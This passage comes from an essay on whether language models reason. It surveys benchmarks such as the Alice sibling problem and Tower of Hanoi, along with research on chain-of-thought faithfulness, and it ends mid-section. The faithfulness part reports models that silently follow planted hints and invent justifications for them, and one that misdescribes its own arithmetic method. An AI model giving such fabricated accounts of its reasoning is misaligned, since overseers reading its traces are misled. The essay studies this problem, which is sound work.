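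Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, used a much shorter problem. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the solver has to say how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has M sisters, the answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. The researchers tested models on four versions:

- 3 brothers and 6 sisters (answer: 7)
- 2 sisters and 4 brothers (answer: 3)
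- 4 sisters and 1 brother (answer: 5)
- 4 brothers and 1 sister (answer: 2)

They gave GPT-4 each version 60 times under each of several sets of instructions. It was nearly always right about the family with four brothers and one sister, but nearly always wrong about the one with four sisters and one brother. Averaged over the four versions, the best model, GPT-4o, was right 65% of the time, and most models were right less than 20% of the time. The most common mistake was to answer M, which leaves Alice out.

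The researchers then kept the opening of the problem but asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, or how many girls are in the family. Models that had never solved the original problem got nearly all of these right, so they could evidently add, follow simple family relations and work out that Alice is a girl. The question about the girls even has the same answer as the original, M + 1. Nezhurina and colleagues concluded that the models had the necessary skills but failed to recognise the same structure in each version. In support of this, average accuracy rose when they added "Alice is female", which the word "she" had already made clear.

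The researchers did not conclude that the models never reasoned. When the larger models gave the right answer, they had usually written correct steps too. Weaker models sometimes reached a right answer through several mistakes that cancelled out, and the researchers marked those answers wrong by hand.

With only four versions, it is hard to tell what GPT-4 was responding to. The versions differ in their numbers and in whether the brothers or the sisters come first. Neither should matter, so sensitivity to either would count against the model, but each would suggest a different shortcut.

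The problem became public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month later and solved nearly every version, including one with Bob in place of Alice. But it did badly on a similar problem that was not yet public. In this one, Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters and Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has (seven, counting Bob). Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, suspected contamination and tested whether it could have this effect. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy on that problem rose from near zero to near perfect on most versions, but it still failed the one about Alice and Bob. This shows that training on one problem can produce the same pattern, though it doesn't prove that Claude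 had been trained on the original.

The 2026 paper also covers reasoning models, which did much better than ordinary ones but were still uneven. DeepSeek-R1 scored 80% on a 2024 mathematics competition for strong high-school students and 59% on a version of the Alice problem about friends. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces scored 94% on a benchmark of competition mathematics and 0.3% on the friends problem. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini did best. They averaged over 70% on the friends problem and two harder ones, with little variation between versions, although Nezhurina and colleagues couldn't rule out contamination in these results either.

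Those reasoning models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the models in GSM-Symbolic from 2024 or before, so neither set of results is strong evidence about the models of late 2026. Running the old questions on new models wouldn't be a fair test, because both sets of templates have been public for years and the experiment with Llama shows that practice on a template can affect results. A fair test needs templates that the model can't have seen.

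### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, another group at Apple, again including Mirzadeh, published a study that drew far more attention. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, kept the rules of a puzzle the same and made the puzzle bigger. They used four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** Move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a resting place. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
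- **Checker Jumping:** Swap a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping. With n of each colour, this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** Get n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving any actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- **Blocks World:** Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern by moving one top block at a time.

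Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode. The models had to list every move in a puzzle, and a program checked each one. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and wrote less. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to nearly zero, which the researchers called a collapse.

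Two other findings surprised the researchers. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote longer traces, but near the point of collapse the traces got shorter, although the models had plenty of room left. And when the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi included a method for solving it, so the model only had to follow the steps, the model still failed at about the same size. Difficulty also depended heavily on the puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. The researchers suspected that larger River Crossing examples were rare on the web and therefore in the training data. They concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

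The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written mostly by the model Claude Opus. Its most damaging objection was that the models had scored zero on River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, namely those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people.

Lawsen also objected that the models had too little room to write their answers. At about 10 tokens per move, the 4,095 moves for 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens. The 8,191 moves for 13 disks take about 82,000, more than the 64,000 tokens that Claude and DeepSeek were allowed. Some models stopped early, with a note that this was to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, though there were only a few trials.

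Gary Marcus, a scientist who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s, called the reply an "error-ridden joke" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* and said that its creator had admitted it was a hoax. The reply did contain errors, and Lawsen had to correct the calculation about tokens. But its objection about River Crossing was right. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs and those with more than 12 disks.

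The revised paper answers the point about output limits fairly well. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the solutions take 127 and 255 moves and fit easily within the limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move usually came at around move 40. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that models misjudge how much they can write. This might explain why a model stops early, but not why it makes an illegal move.

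Lawsen's result with the short program is weak evidence of reasoning, because a model could write the program from memory. The program is a standard exercise for beginners, and Shojaee and colleagues point out that solutions to all these puzzles are probably in the training data.

The failure may be less mysterious than the word "collapse" implies. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a small, constant chance of error per move would make accuracy fall steeply. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18% of the time, which is what an error rate of 0.67% per move would produce. The same rate would give 43% with seven disks and 3% with nine. A constant rate can't be the whole explanation, because Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10, and in River Crossing it went wrong after about four moves. Randomness in choosing tokens wasn't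 the main cause of the errors either, since DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse when it always chose the most likely token.

If models know the method but make mistakes carrying it out, it isn't surprising that giving them the method didn't help. A person who knows how to do long division doesn't need a reminder of the method, but may still make a mistake in a page-long calculation. A model that fails this way isn't reasoning by Lawrence and Maasch's definition, but it could be reasoning badly by Broome's.

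### Marcus on people who fail too

Many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus welcomed the Apple study but accepted this as a weakness in its argument. He replied first that people invented computers to do long, tedious calculations reliably, so an artificial general intelligence (AGI) should combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability rather than repeat human slips in arithmetic. He also argued that people often fail for lack of memory, which doesn't explain why a model with gigabytes of memory fails.

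The answer about reliability is sensible advice for anyone buying software, but whether a system is reliable is a separate question from whether it reasons. Someone who forgets to carry the one may be too unreliable to run a power station and still be reasoning. Marcus's point about memory is more relevant, because he argues that the same failure has different causes in people and in models. But the gigabytes he mentions mostly hold what a model learned in training. A record of where the disks are now would help with a long puzzle, and a model has to work that out from the moves it has written so far. The fair comparison would be with people who write out 255 moves on paper without touching any disks. Shojaee and colleagues compared models only with each other, so their study doesn't show how those people would do.

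Mirzadeh told Marcus that the argument had never been that people have no limits. He thinks the models' traces and their failure to follow a method they are given show that their process "is not logical and intelligent". That would be a stronger argument than one based on scores alone, if the traces reflect the process.

The dispute discredited the results for the impossible river crossings and the tallest towers, but not the findings about smaller puzzles. Leading reasoning models of early 2025 failed on those even when they were given the method and had plenty of room to write out the solution. Four puzzles never justified the general conclusion about barriers to reasoning, and later progress counts against it. A system that can find a new proof of VP ≠ VNP may still make mistakes moving disks in the Tower of Hanoi, but it has not come up against a general barrier to solving problems in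 many steps.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

Nezhurina and colleagues complain that the Apple study varied the length and difficulty of the puzzles, so a failure might have several causes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) avoids this problem by keeping every question easy. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. In one question, the model must count the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

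They tested 18 models. On a single try, the five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Under a stricter rule, which gave credit only if a model was consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 86%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best of them was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with 92.4%. When one success in several tries was enough, all five solved every family. The models had the ability to answer but did not use it every time, which is the difference between competence and performance.

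A solver with a steady 97% chance of being right would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time, and sixteen in a row 61%. So the fall from about 97% to 86% doesn't by itself show that the models used shortcuts, because occasional slips would have the same effect. It does show that a model can score high on one try and still be quite unreliable.

Many of the failures may come from misperceiving a picture rather than from poor reasoning, as when someone miscounts mugs because two of them overlap. Questions that depend on seeing a picture accurately accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those questions than with text.

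Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This is a sensible way to find weak points, but the resulting score doesn't estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. People would look unreliable too if they were tested on close variants of questions that people had got wrong, such as the one about the soup on the table.

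To say that models are less consistent than people, we would need to know how people do under the same rule. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that "a majority of humans can complete", but that standard applies to each task separately. It doesn't tell us how often one person, answering every variant several times, would get them all right. Without that figure, we can't tell whether 86% is better or worse than a person would do, or about the same. A person might get bored and misread a sign, but we can't assume that people would make mistakes as often as the models do, because many of the questions are very easy.

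Other benchmarks with human results don't fill this gap. *CARETS* (2022), a test that varies questions about pictures, based its human score on the majority answer of five people, which hides individual mistakes. If each person were right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and they erred independently, the majority would be right 99% of the time. ReliabilityBench has 401 questions, each in 27 wordings, and results from 189 people. But *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) reports that the ReliabilityBench data contain no information about individual participants, so they can't show how consistent any one person was. The closest human evidence is Studdiford and Lupyan's finding that people who missed an everyday puzzle tended to miss it again, but repeating an error doesn't earn a high score.

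### Reasoners who waver and shortcuts that hold

People's answers also shift with the wording, as they do on the selection task, so failing a variation test doesn't prove that a solver wasn't reasoning. But a failure does show something that affected the answer, which an ordinary benchmark score doesn't. If a remark that five kiwis were small changes a model's total from 190 to 185, the remark helped cause the mistake. The model may still have reasoned correctly about everything else. In the example from o1-mini, the model correctly doubled 44 and added the three days, and its only mistake was to subtract the small kiwis.

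Passing is just as hard to interpret, because some shortcuts still give correct answers after every change the experimenter thinks of. A program that finds the number of sisters and adds one would solve all four versions of the Alice problem, as well as versions with Bob's family or with 60 more siblings, without representing a family. An experimenter could expose this shortcut by asking how many sisters Alice's *sister* has. The correct answer is M, because she counts Alice but not herself, but the program would output M + 1.

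Someone could repair the program by having it add one only when the question is about a brother. It would then fail if Alice had a half-brother with sisters of his own, and someone could repair that too. After enough repairs, the program would keep track of who is related to whom and work out the answer from that, and it would be odd to still call this a shortcut. But a table that stored the answer to every version tested would also pass. To tell the two apart, the experimenter would have to keep finding versions that are not in the table, or find out how the answer is produced.

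## Whether the written steps are the steps that produced the answer

Before answering, a reasoning model writes out steps that seem to show how it gets its answer. To use those steps as evidence, we first need to ask whether they are correct, whether they caused the answer, and whether they mention everything that did.

Suppose 30% of the people in a country own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. What percentage of the whole population owns at least four? The options are 0.084%, 24%, 4.67%, 7.2% and 15.6%, and someone has added a remark that a professor thinks the answer is 7.2%. Here are three ways a model could arrive at 7.2%, which is right:

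| What the model writes | What produces the answer | Correct? | Caused the answer? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, so 7.2% | The calculation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, so 7.2% | The professor's opinion, whatever the model writes | Yes | No | No |
| 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.72, but 72% isn't an option, so the professor is probably right | The failed calculation and the professor's opinion | No | Yes | Yes |

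The first two traces are identical, so nobody could tell them apart by reading. Anyone who knows arithmetic can check whether the steps are correct, but it takes an experiment to find out whether they caused the answer and whether anything else did. Both of these causal questions are about faithfulness, which Nwadike and colleagues recommend measuring separately from trace correctness.

### Altering a step

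The television question comes from an experiment by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Without any professor, their model calculated correctly and chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the model's second sentence and had it continue from there. It worked out that 20% of 30% is 6% and, since 6% wasn't an option, chose 4.67%. If the written steps had been only for show, the model should have stuck with 7.2%. (It didn't follow the altered step perfectly, though, because 7.2% is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is.)

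Lanham and colleagues ran this test on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They also cut traces short and asked the model to answer immediately. The full trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. The model may have needed the steps for algebra, where a trace raised its score from 28% to 43%, but not for the easiest science questions, where it scored 96% with or without one. On a set of logic questions, however, the answers also depended heavily on the trace even though it raised the score by only about one point, so written steps can affect a model's answers without making them much more accurate.

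An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have corrected the planted mistake, as a careful person would, or its answer may not have depended on that step. Cutting the trace short avoids this problem because it introduces no mistake to correct.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the influence of each step separately. They changed the numbers in a step slightly and recorded how far the model's confidence in its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps altered too, then averaged the two changes:

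score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

The second measurement detects steps that act as a backup. Suppose altering a step lowers the model's confidence only from 95% to 94% when the earlier steps are intact, but from 40% to 10% when they aren't. The score is then ½ (0.01 + 0.30) = 0.155, so the step matters even though the answer usually doesn't depend on it.

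Zhao and colleagues called a step "decorative" if it scored 0.005 or less. On a benchmark of competition mathematics, over 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B met this definition. Some of these steps were checks. After the researchers altered earlier numbers, a model might write a correct check that would have fixed the error but still give the wrong answer. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps had little effect on another model's accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it.

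A large part of a trace may therefore be padding, but some of it affects the answer. A step with a low score can still be part of the reasoning. When someone solving a problem tries an idea and gives it up, that idea was part of her search, even if it had almost no effect on her final answer. Researchers don't yet agree on which parts of a trace influence the answer most. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tend to matter more, but *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study in which altering steps stopped having any effect 70% to 85% of the way through.

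### Planting a hint

Altering a written step can show that it affected the answer, but not whether something unwritten also did. To find that out, researchers plant a cue and see whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions with the options reordered so that the right answer was always (A). The pattern influenced the models' answers to new questions, but their explanations didn't mention it.

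In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured A, and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. When it had used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Brevity doesn't explain the omissions, because the traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average.

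The researchers then trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems to make it rely more on its trace. It mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, they rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. It often invented a justification instead. In Anthropic's illustration, a hint suggests that fish increases the risk of cancer, and the model writes a long argument that it does.

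Anthropic acknowledges that these questions were too easy to require written steps. On a harder problem, a model may have to write down what it relies on.

More recent results vary widely. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave six types of hint to 12 models that anyone can download. When a hint changed the answer, the models mentioned it from 39.7% of the time (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Training methods and model family predicted the rate better than size did. Young also used three automatic methods to judge whether the same 10,276 traces acknowledged the hint, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points depending on the method.

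Reasoning models do seem to mention cues more often than ordinary chatbots. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), James Chua and Owain Evans report that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned one kind of cue in 59% of the answers it had switched, compared with 7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither model ever mentioned a second kind of cue. But the extra training doesn't always help. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 study in which rewarding models only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy.

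Traces can also mislead when nobody has planted anything. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, who found models answering "yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?", which can't both be true. A general tendency to answer "yes" would explain this, but a reader who saw only one of the traces would have no reason to suspect it.

### Leaving out a hint is not the same as doing nothing

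Suppose a professor's remark leads a model to write down reasons in favour of C, and the model then chooses C because of those reasons. The trace never mentions the professor, but it still helped to cause the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests would wrongly count such a trace as unfaithful when it is only incomplete.

They tested this by swapping traces between two versions of a question:

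1. The model answers the plain question and writes a trace, T₁.
2. It answers the same question with the hint added and writes another trace, T₂, which doesn't mention the hint.
3. The researchers add the hint to the question but make the model use T₁. Any change must come directly from the hint.
4. They remove the hint but make the model use T₂. Any change must come through the trace.

If P is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, then:

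direct effect = P(hint, T₁) − P(no hint, T₁)

effect through the trace = P(no hint, T₂) − P(no hint, T₁)

For example, suppose the model gives the hinted answer 5% of the time with the plain question and T₁. Adding the hint to the question raises this to 25%, and replacing T₁ with T₂ instead raises it to 45%. The hint's direct effect is 20 percentage points and its effect through the trace is 40, even though T₂ never mentions the hint.

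Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor's hint had a clear effect through the trace in all three small models they tested, on all three question sets. When they hid the answer in the question's metadata instead, the direct effect was generally larger. This suggests that the models often took the answer from the metadata and then wrote a justification for it.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. In 16 attempts, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, which they take as a sign that many of its traces were merely incomplete. Even so, someone who reads only one trace may see no mention of the professor. Their automatic judge also detected only 31% of mentions. However, when they repeated some of their other tests using only traces that contained none of the hint's words, the findings held.

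They are right that a model can leave out a cue and still use what it wrote, but such a trace can badly mislead its reader. Someone who reads a persuasive argument for C without knowing about the professor can't tell that the model might have argued just as well for B if the professor had preferred it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggests in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) thinking of a trace more as a scratchpad for memory and planning than as an account of how the model reasoned. A model may need the scratchpad to reach its answer even if the scratchpad leaves out some of the reasoning. This leaves open whether the words themselves matter, and some models do better after writing no words at all.

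### Dots in place of steps

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) trained a small transformer to say whether a list of two-digit strings contains three that add up to zero in each column, keeping only the last digit of each total. The list 01, 10, 73 and 27 does, because 10, 73 and 27 give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 in the first column and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10 in the second. On longer versions of the puzzle, models that had to answer immediately did badly, even with five times as much training. When the model produced a row of dots first, it got every answer right.

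The dots contain no information about the puzzle, but the network performs calculations at each of them. At one dot it can add the first pair of digits to the second, at another the first pair to the third, and so on. Its next layer can then check whether any remaining pair brings one of these sums to zero, without any of the sums appearing in the text.

Dots only help with work the network can do in parallel. They don't overcome its fixed depth, because the model writes down no result that a later step could build on. The model also needed special training, including examples with the sums written out in a suitable form. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced an ordinary chatbot's trace with dots, and its accuracy didn't improve.

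Newer models can benefit from filler without that training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting the variables in code. They inserted the same filler, such as a list of animals, before every answer. Many of the models improved, by up to 13 percentage points.

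Filler can improve a model's answers even when the model doesn't use it to work on the question. In one of the researchers' multiplication tests, the improvement remained even when they stopped the filler positions from receiving any information about the problem. The filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention. Filler also helped less than ordinary written steps, so the words in a trace may still matter, at least for harder problems.

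### Wrong steps beside right answers

Long traces in ordinary English are hard to check, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (*Beyond Semantics*, 2025) used traces that a program could check. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes of 30 by 30 squares. Each training example contained a maze, a record of the standard search method A* exploring it, and the path. The models learned to write a similar record before giving their own path.

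One model solved 80% of new mazes of the type it had trained on, and 97.7% of its correct paths followed a fully valid record of steps. Another, trained on more open, cave-like mazes, solved 56%, and 81% of its correct paths followed a valid record. So both models sometimes gave a right answer after wrong steps. The researchers interpret this as a weak connection between valid steps and correct answers, but their strict test counted a record as invalid if it contained a single illegal operation. A long record can easily contain one even when errors are rare, so many of the invalid records may have been almost entirely correct.

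Results from further training that rewarded only correct paths support the researchers' view more strongly. The cave-trained model's success rate rose from 56% to 89%, while its share of valid records fell from 81% to 43%.

In one experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues paired each training maze with the record from a different maze. The resulting models wrote records that were never valid for the maze they were solving, yet they did about as well as models trained on matching records, or better. On the first type of maze, the model trained on mismatched records solved 83%, compared with 80% for the model trained on matching records and 10% for a model trained without records. On one unfamiliar type, the cave-trained model with mismatched records solved 95%, compared with 62% for the one with matching records.

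A record of a different maze can't have helped the network by describing the maze it had to solve. Writing the record may have given the network room for other calculations, as writing dots can. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from Kambhampati's research group, suggests that the benefit comes from a consistent pattern in the training data, whatever the pattern means. But these models never had records that matched their mazes, so they had to learn to solve mazes without them. A model trained on matching records might still rely on them, which researchers could test by altering its records one entry at a time.

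None of this research was on the model that solved the unit distance problem. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that anyone who wanted to know how it did so could look at the chain of thought OpenAI had released. Quanta points out that OpenAI had released a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with another model's help. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their reasoning models' raw traces, so outsiders can't examine or alter the original steps.

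### Steps inside the network

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for steps the model never writes down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It answers "Austin" straight away. It might do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might just have learned that "Austin" often appears near "Dallas" and "capital".

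The researchers used a second network to break the model's activity down into "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea. Features for Dallas appeared to activate features for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". To test this, they replaced the Texas features with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The researchers had changed nothing in the sentence, which still mentioned Dallas, and there were no written steps to change. If the model had only linked Dallas with Austin, substituting California at the intermediate step should not have produced the capital of California. So an unwritten process can have an intermediate step, and changing this one changed the conclusion to match, as it should in an inference. The researchers also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin working alongside the two-step route. Recall and inference can both contribute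 to the same output, so the question of which one the model "really" used may have no simple answer.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Its features come from an approximation of the model, so the California result, which came from changing the model itself, is more convincing than a diagram of features would be.

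The same study shows that a model can explain its answer with a valid method it did not use. When Claude added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the rough size of the total while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one.

Millière and Buckner describe research on longer chains. Yiwei Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on puzzles such as finding c when a program sets a to 5, b to a, and c to b. They then altered its internal states to see how it worked out the answer. The network had started with crude shortcuts, but by the end of training it followed the links from one variable to the next by a method that didn't depend on the names or values. It had trained only on such puzzles, so the result shows that a transformer can learn this method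 but doesn't show that every chatbot has learned it.

Ordinary language models may have something similar for syllogisms. Millière and Buckner cite evidence of a circuit (a part of the network that performs a particular job) that processes syllogisms the same way whatever their subject. Information the model has learned about the world can override this circuit when the conclusion is hard to believe. If that is right, a model may answer a syllogism incorrectly even though part of it has processed the argument correctly, which would be a failure of performance rather than competence.

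Finding information inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. Baherwani and colleagues trained a simple program to predict the right answer from a model's activity during the filler. It predicted better when the filler was a list of animals than when it was a series of numbers. To test whether the model used this information, they copied activity from the model's early layers during the animal filler into a run with the number filler. This recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy between the two fillers. The copied activity evidently affected the answers, although it may only have set up a later calculation.

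Internal activity can also show when written steps come too late to affect the answer. Baherwani and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Boppana and colleagues could read a model's final answer from its internal activity long before anyone could have guessed it from the trace. Zhao and colleagues altered the activity at a written check that the model had been ignoring, and the model then used the check and corrected its earlier mistake. Whether a model uses a sentence it has written seems to depend partly on internal activity that the text doesn't show.

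### People who cannot say why

People are often wrong about what led them to an answer. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this, including a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier that closely resembles a hint test. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution is to attach a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually brushed against a cord so that it swung. Many then found the solution within a minute. When he asked how they had thought of it, some said it had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging through trees. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord.

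Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave the position of the pair as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by thinking of a plausible cause rather than observing what went on in their minds. Their explanations may still be right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

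*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* asks why we should expect more of language models than of people, when we accept that people's explanations leave out some of what influenced them. This is a good reply to the argument that a model can't be reasoning because its trace omits something or gets it wrong. The people who tied Maier's cords together had surely done some reasoning, even though most of them couldn't say what had prompted it. They wouldn't count as having reasoned if reasoning required an accurate and complete report of its own causes.

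If people often invent their explanations, we should be careful with those too, but that doesn't make a model's trace any more trustworthy. A bank may want to know whether an applicant's postcode affected a model's loan decision. It doesn't help to know that a human loan officer might also have left the postcode out of an explanation. The bank would do better to change the postcode and see whether the decision changes.

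Maier's participants explained themselves after they had solved the problem, so their explanations couldn't have helped them solve it. A model writes its trace before its answer, and the trace can affect the answer. In this respect the trace is more like the working of someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper. She needs the partial results, and if someone changes one without her noticing, her total will be wrong. If she also writes in the margin that she chose this method because it is the quickest, that remark may be no more reliable than the shoppers' reasons for choosing their stockings. A model's trace can contain both working and remarks of this kind, often in the same paragraph.

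## A workable criterion, applied to people and machines

A criterion for reasoning has to include the people who tied Maier's cords together but couldn't say what had prompted the solution. It also has to allow for mistakes, exclude a table of stored answers, and be testable by experiment.

The forum writer eggsyntax came close to a definition like this while asking whether language models can reason in general. In *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024), eggsyntax took general reasoning to mean thinking carefully and precisely, step by step, and being able to do this in novel situations. A later and fuller version has four parts:

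- the ability to do deduction, induction and abduction
- doing them carefully, step by step, "without many errors that a better reasoner could avoid"
- being able to do so in new domains
- using all of this to build a self-consistent internal model of the domain

An earlier draft allowed almost no errors, apart from those that come with induction or abduction on limited data. Another forum member replied that people make many errors but still manage, because they can tell at better than chance when they are likely to be right and can build on that.

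The later wording suits people better. The doctor who diagnosed flu in a patient with malaria made an error that even a better reasoner with the same evidence could not have avoided, so it doesn't count against her. Diagnosing a broken leg from the same fever would have been an avoidable error. The word "many" also allows a few avoidable mistakes, such as a dropped minus sign.

But if we compare people with a better reasoner, whether they reason depends on what other reasoners exist, and it shouldn't. If someone builds a machine that never drops a minus sign, many human errors become errors that a better reasoner could avoid, even though people think just as they did before. If we instead compare people with the best reasoner imaginable, every logical error is avoidable.

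eggsyntax came to doubt the part about internal models. Reasoning is essentially a procedure, whereas a model of a domain is a way of representing knowledge, and someone could in theory make a series of deductions by attending only to the step in front of her. A clerk can get from 3x + 6 = 21 to x = 5 without knowing that x is a number of theatre tickets. She might need a broader view to choose which steps to take, as eggsyntax acknowledged. Nwadike and colleagues likewise reject the idea that reasoning requires a model of the world, because it confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs. A person who reasons about soup probably does need some model of a kitchen, but as a source of premises.

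The part about new domains belongs to general reasoning, which is a stronger notion than reasoning. eggsyntax notes that people aren't fully general reasoners either, at least without tools. Seven-dimensional noughts and crosses has simple rules, but hardly anyone could play it in their head. So a criterion that people can meet has to apply to one domain at a time.

### Four conditions

The following criterion is a synthesis. Its parts come from the definitions and experiments described so far, but none of those works proposes it in this form. A system reasons in a domain to the degree that it meets four conditions:

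1. Dependence: its conclusions depend on the content of the premises through intermediate states.
2. Control: changing those states changes the conclusion accordingly.
3. Range: dependence and control hold in new cases and under irrelevant changes.
4. Correction: its errors are limited, and it can correct them.

A domain can be as narrow as syllogisms or chess. An intermediate state is whatever carries information from the premises to the conclusion, such as a note on paper, a sentence in a reasoning trace, a belief, or a pattern of activity in a network. It doesn't have to be an intermediate conclusion, so an inference with only one step can qualify. When you hear that rain is forecast and conclude that your friend will cancel her bike ride, your belief that she cancels in the rain is an intermediate state. If you had believed that she rides in any weather, you would have concluded that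 she would go.

"Accordingly" means that the new conclusion relates to the altered state in the same way that the old conclusion related to the original one. The rule connecting them can be a bad one. For example, a student hears that soup on a stove gets hot and that this soup is hot, and she concludes that it must have been on a stove. She has committed the fallacy of affirming the consequent, but her conclusions still change with her premises. If the premise had been about microwaves, she would have concluded that the soup must have been in a microwave.

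Wilt, whose brain fault takes him from wilted lettuce to twelve wins for the Patriots, presumably has no such pattern. If someone tells him that the lettuce is fresh, or that the cucumbers have wilted, the fault leads him to no corresponding conclusion about football. The criterion replaces the philosophers' undefined "right kind of causation" with a pattern that an experimenter can look for. It is imperfect, because a stranger fault that systematically linked the state of every vegetable to a number of wins might also meet it.

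### Testing the conditions

Each condition needs a test that a system could fail.

| Condition | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
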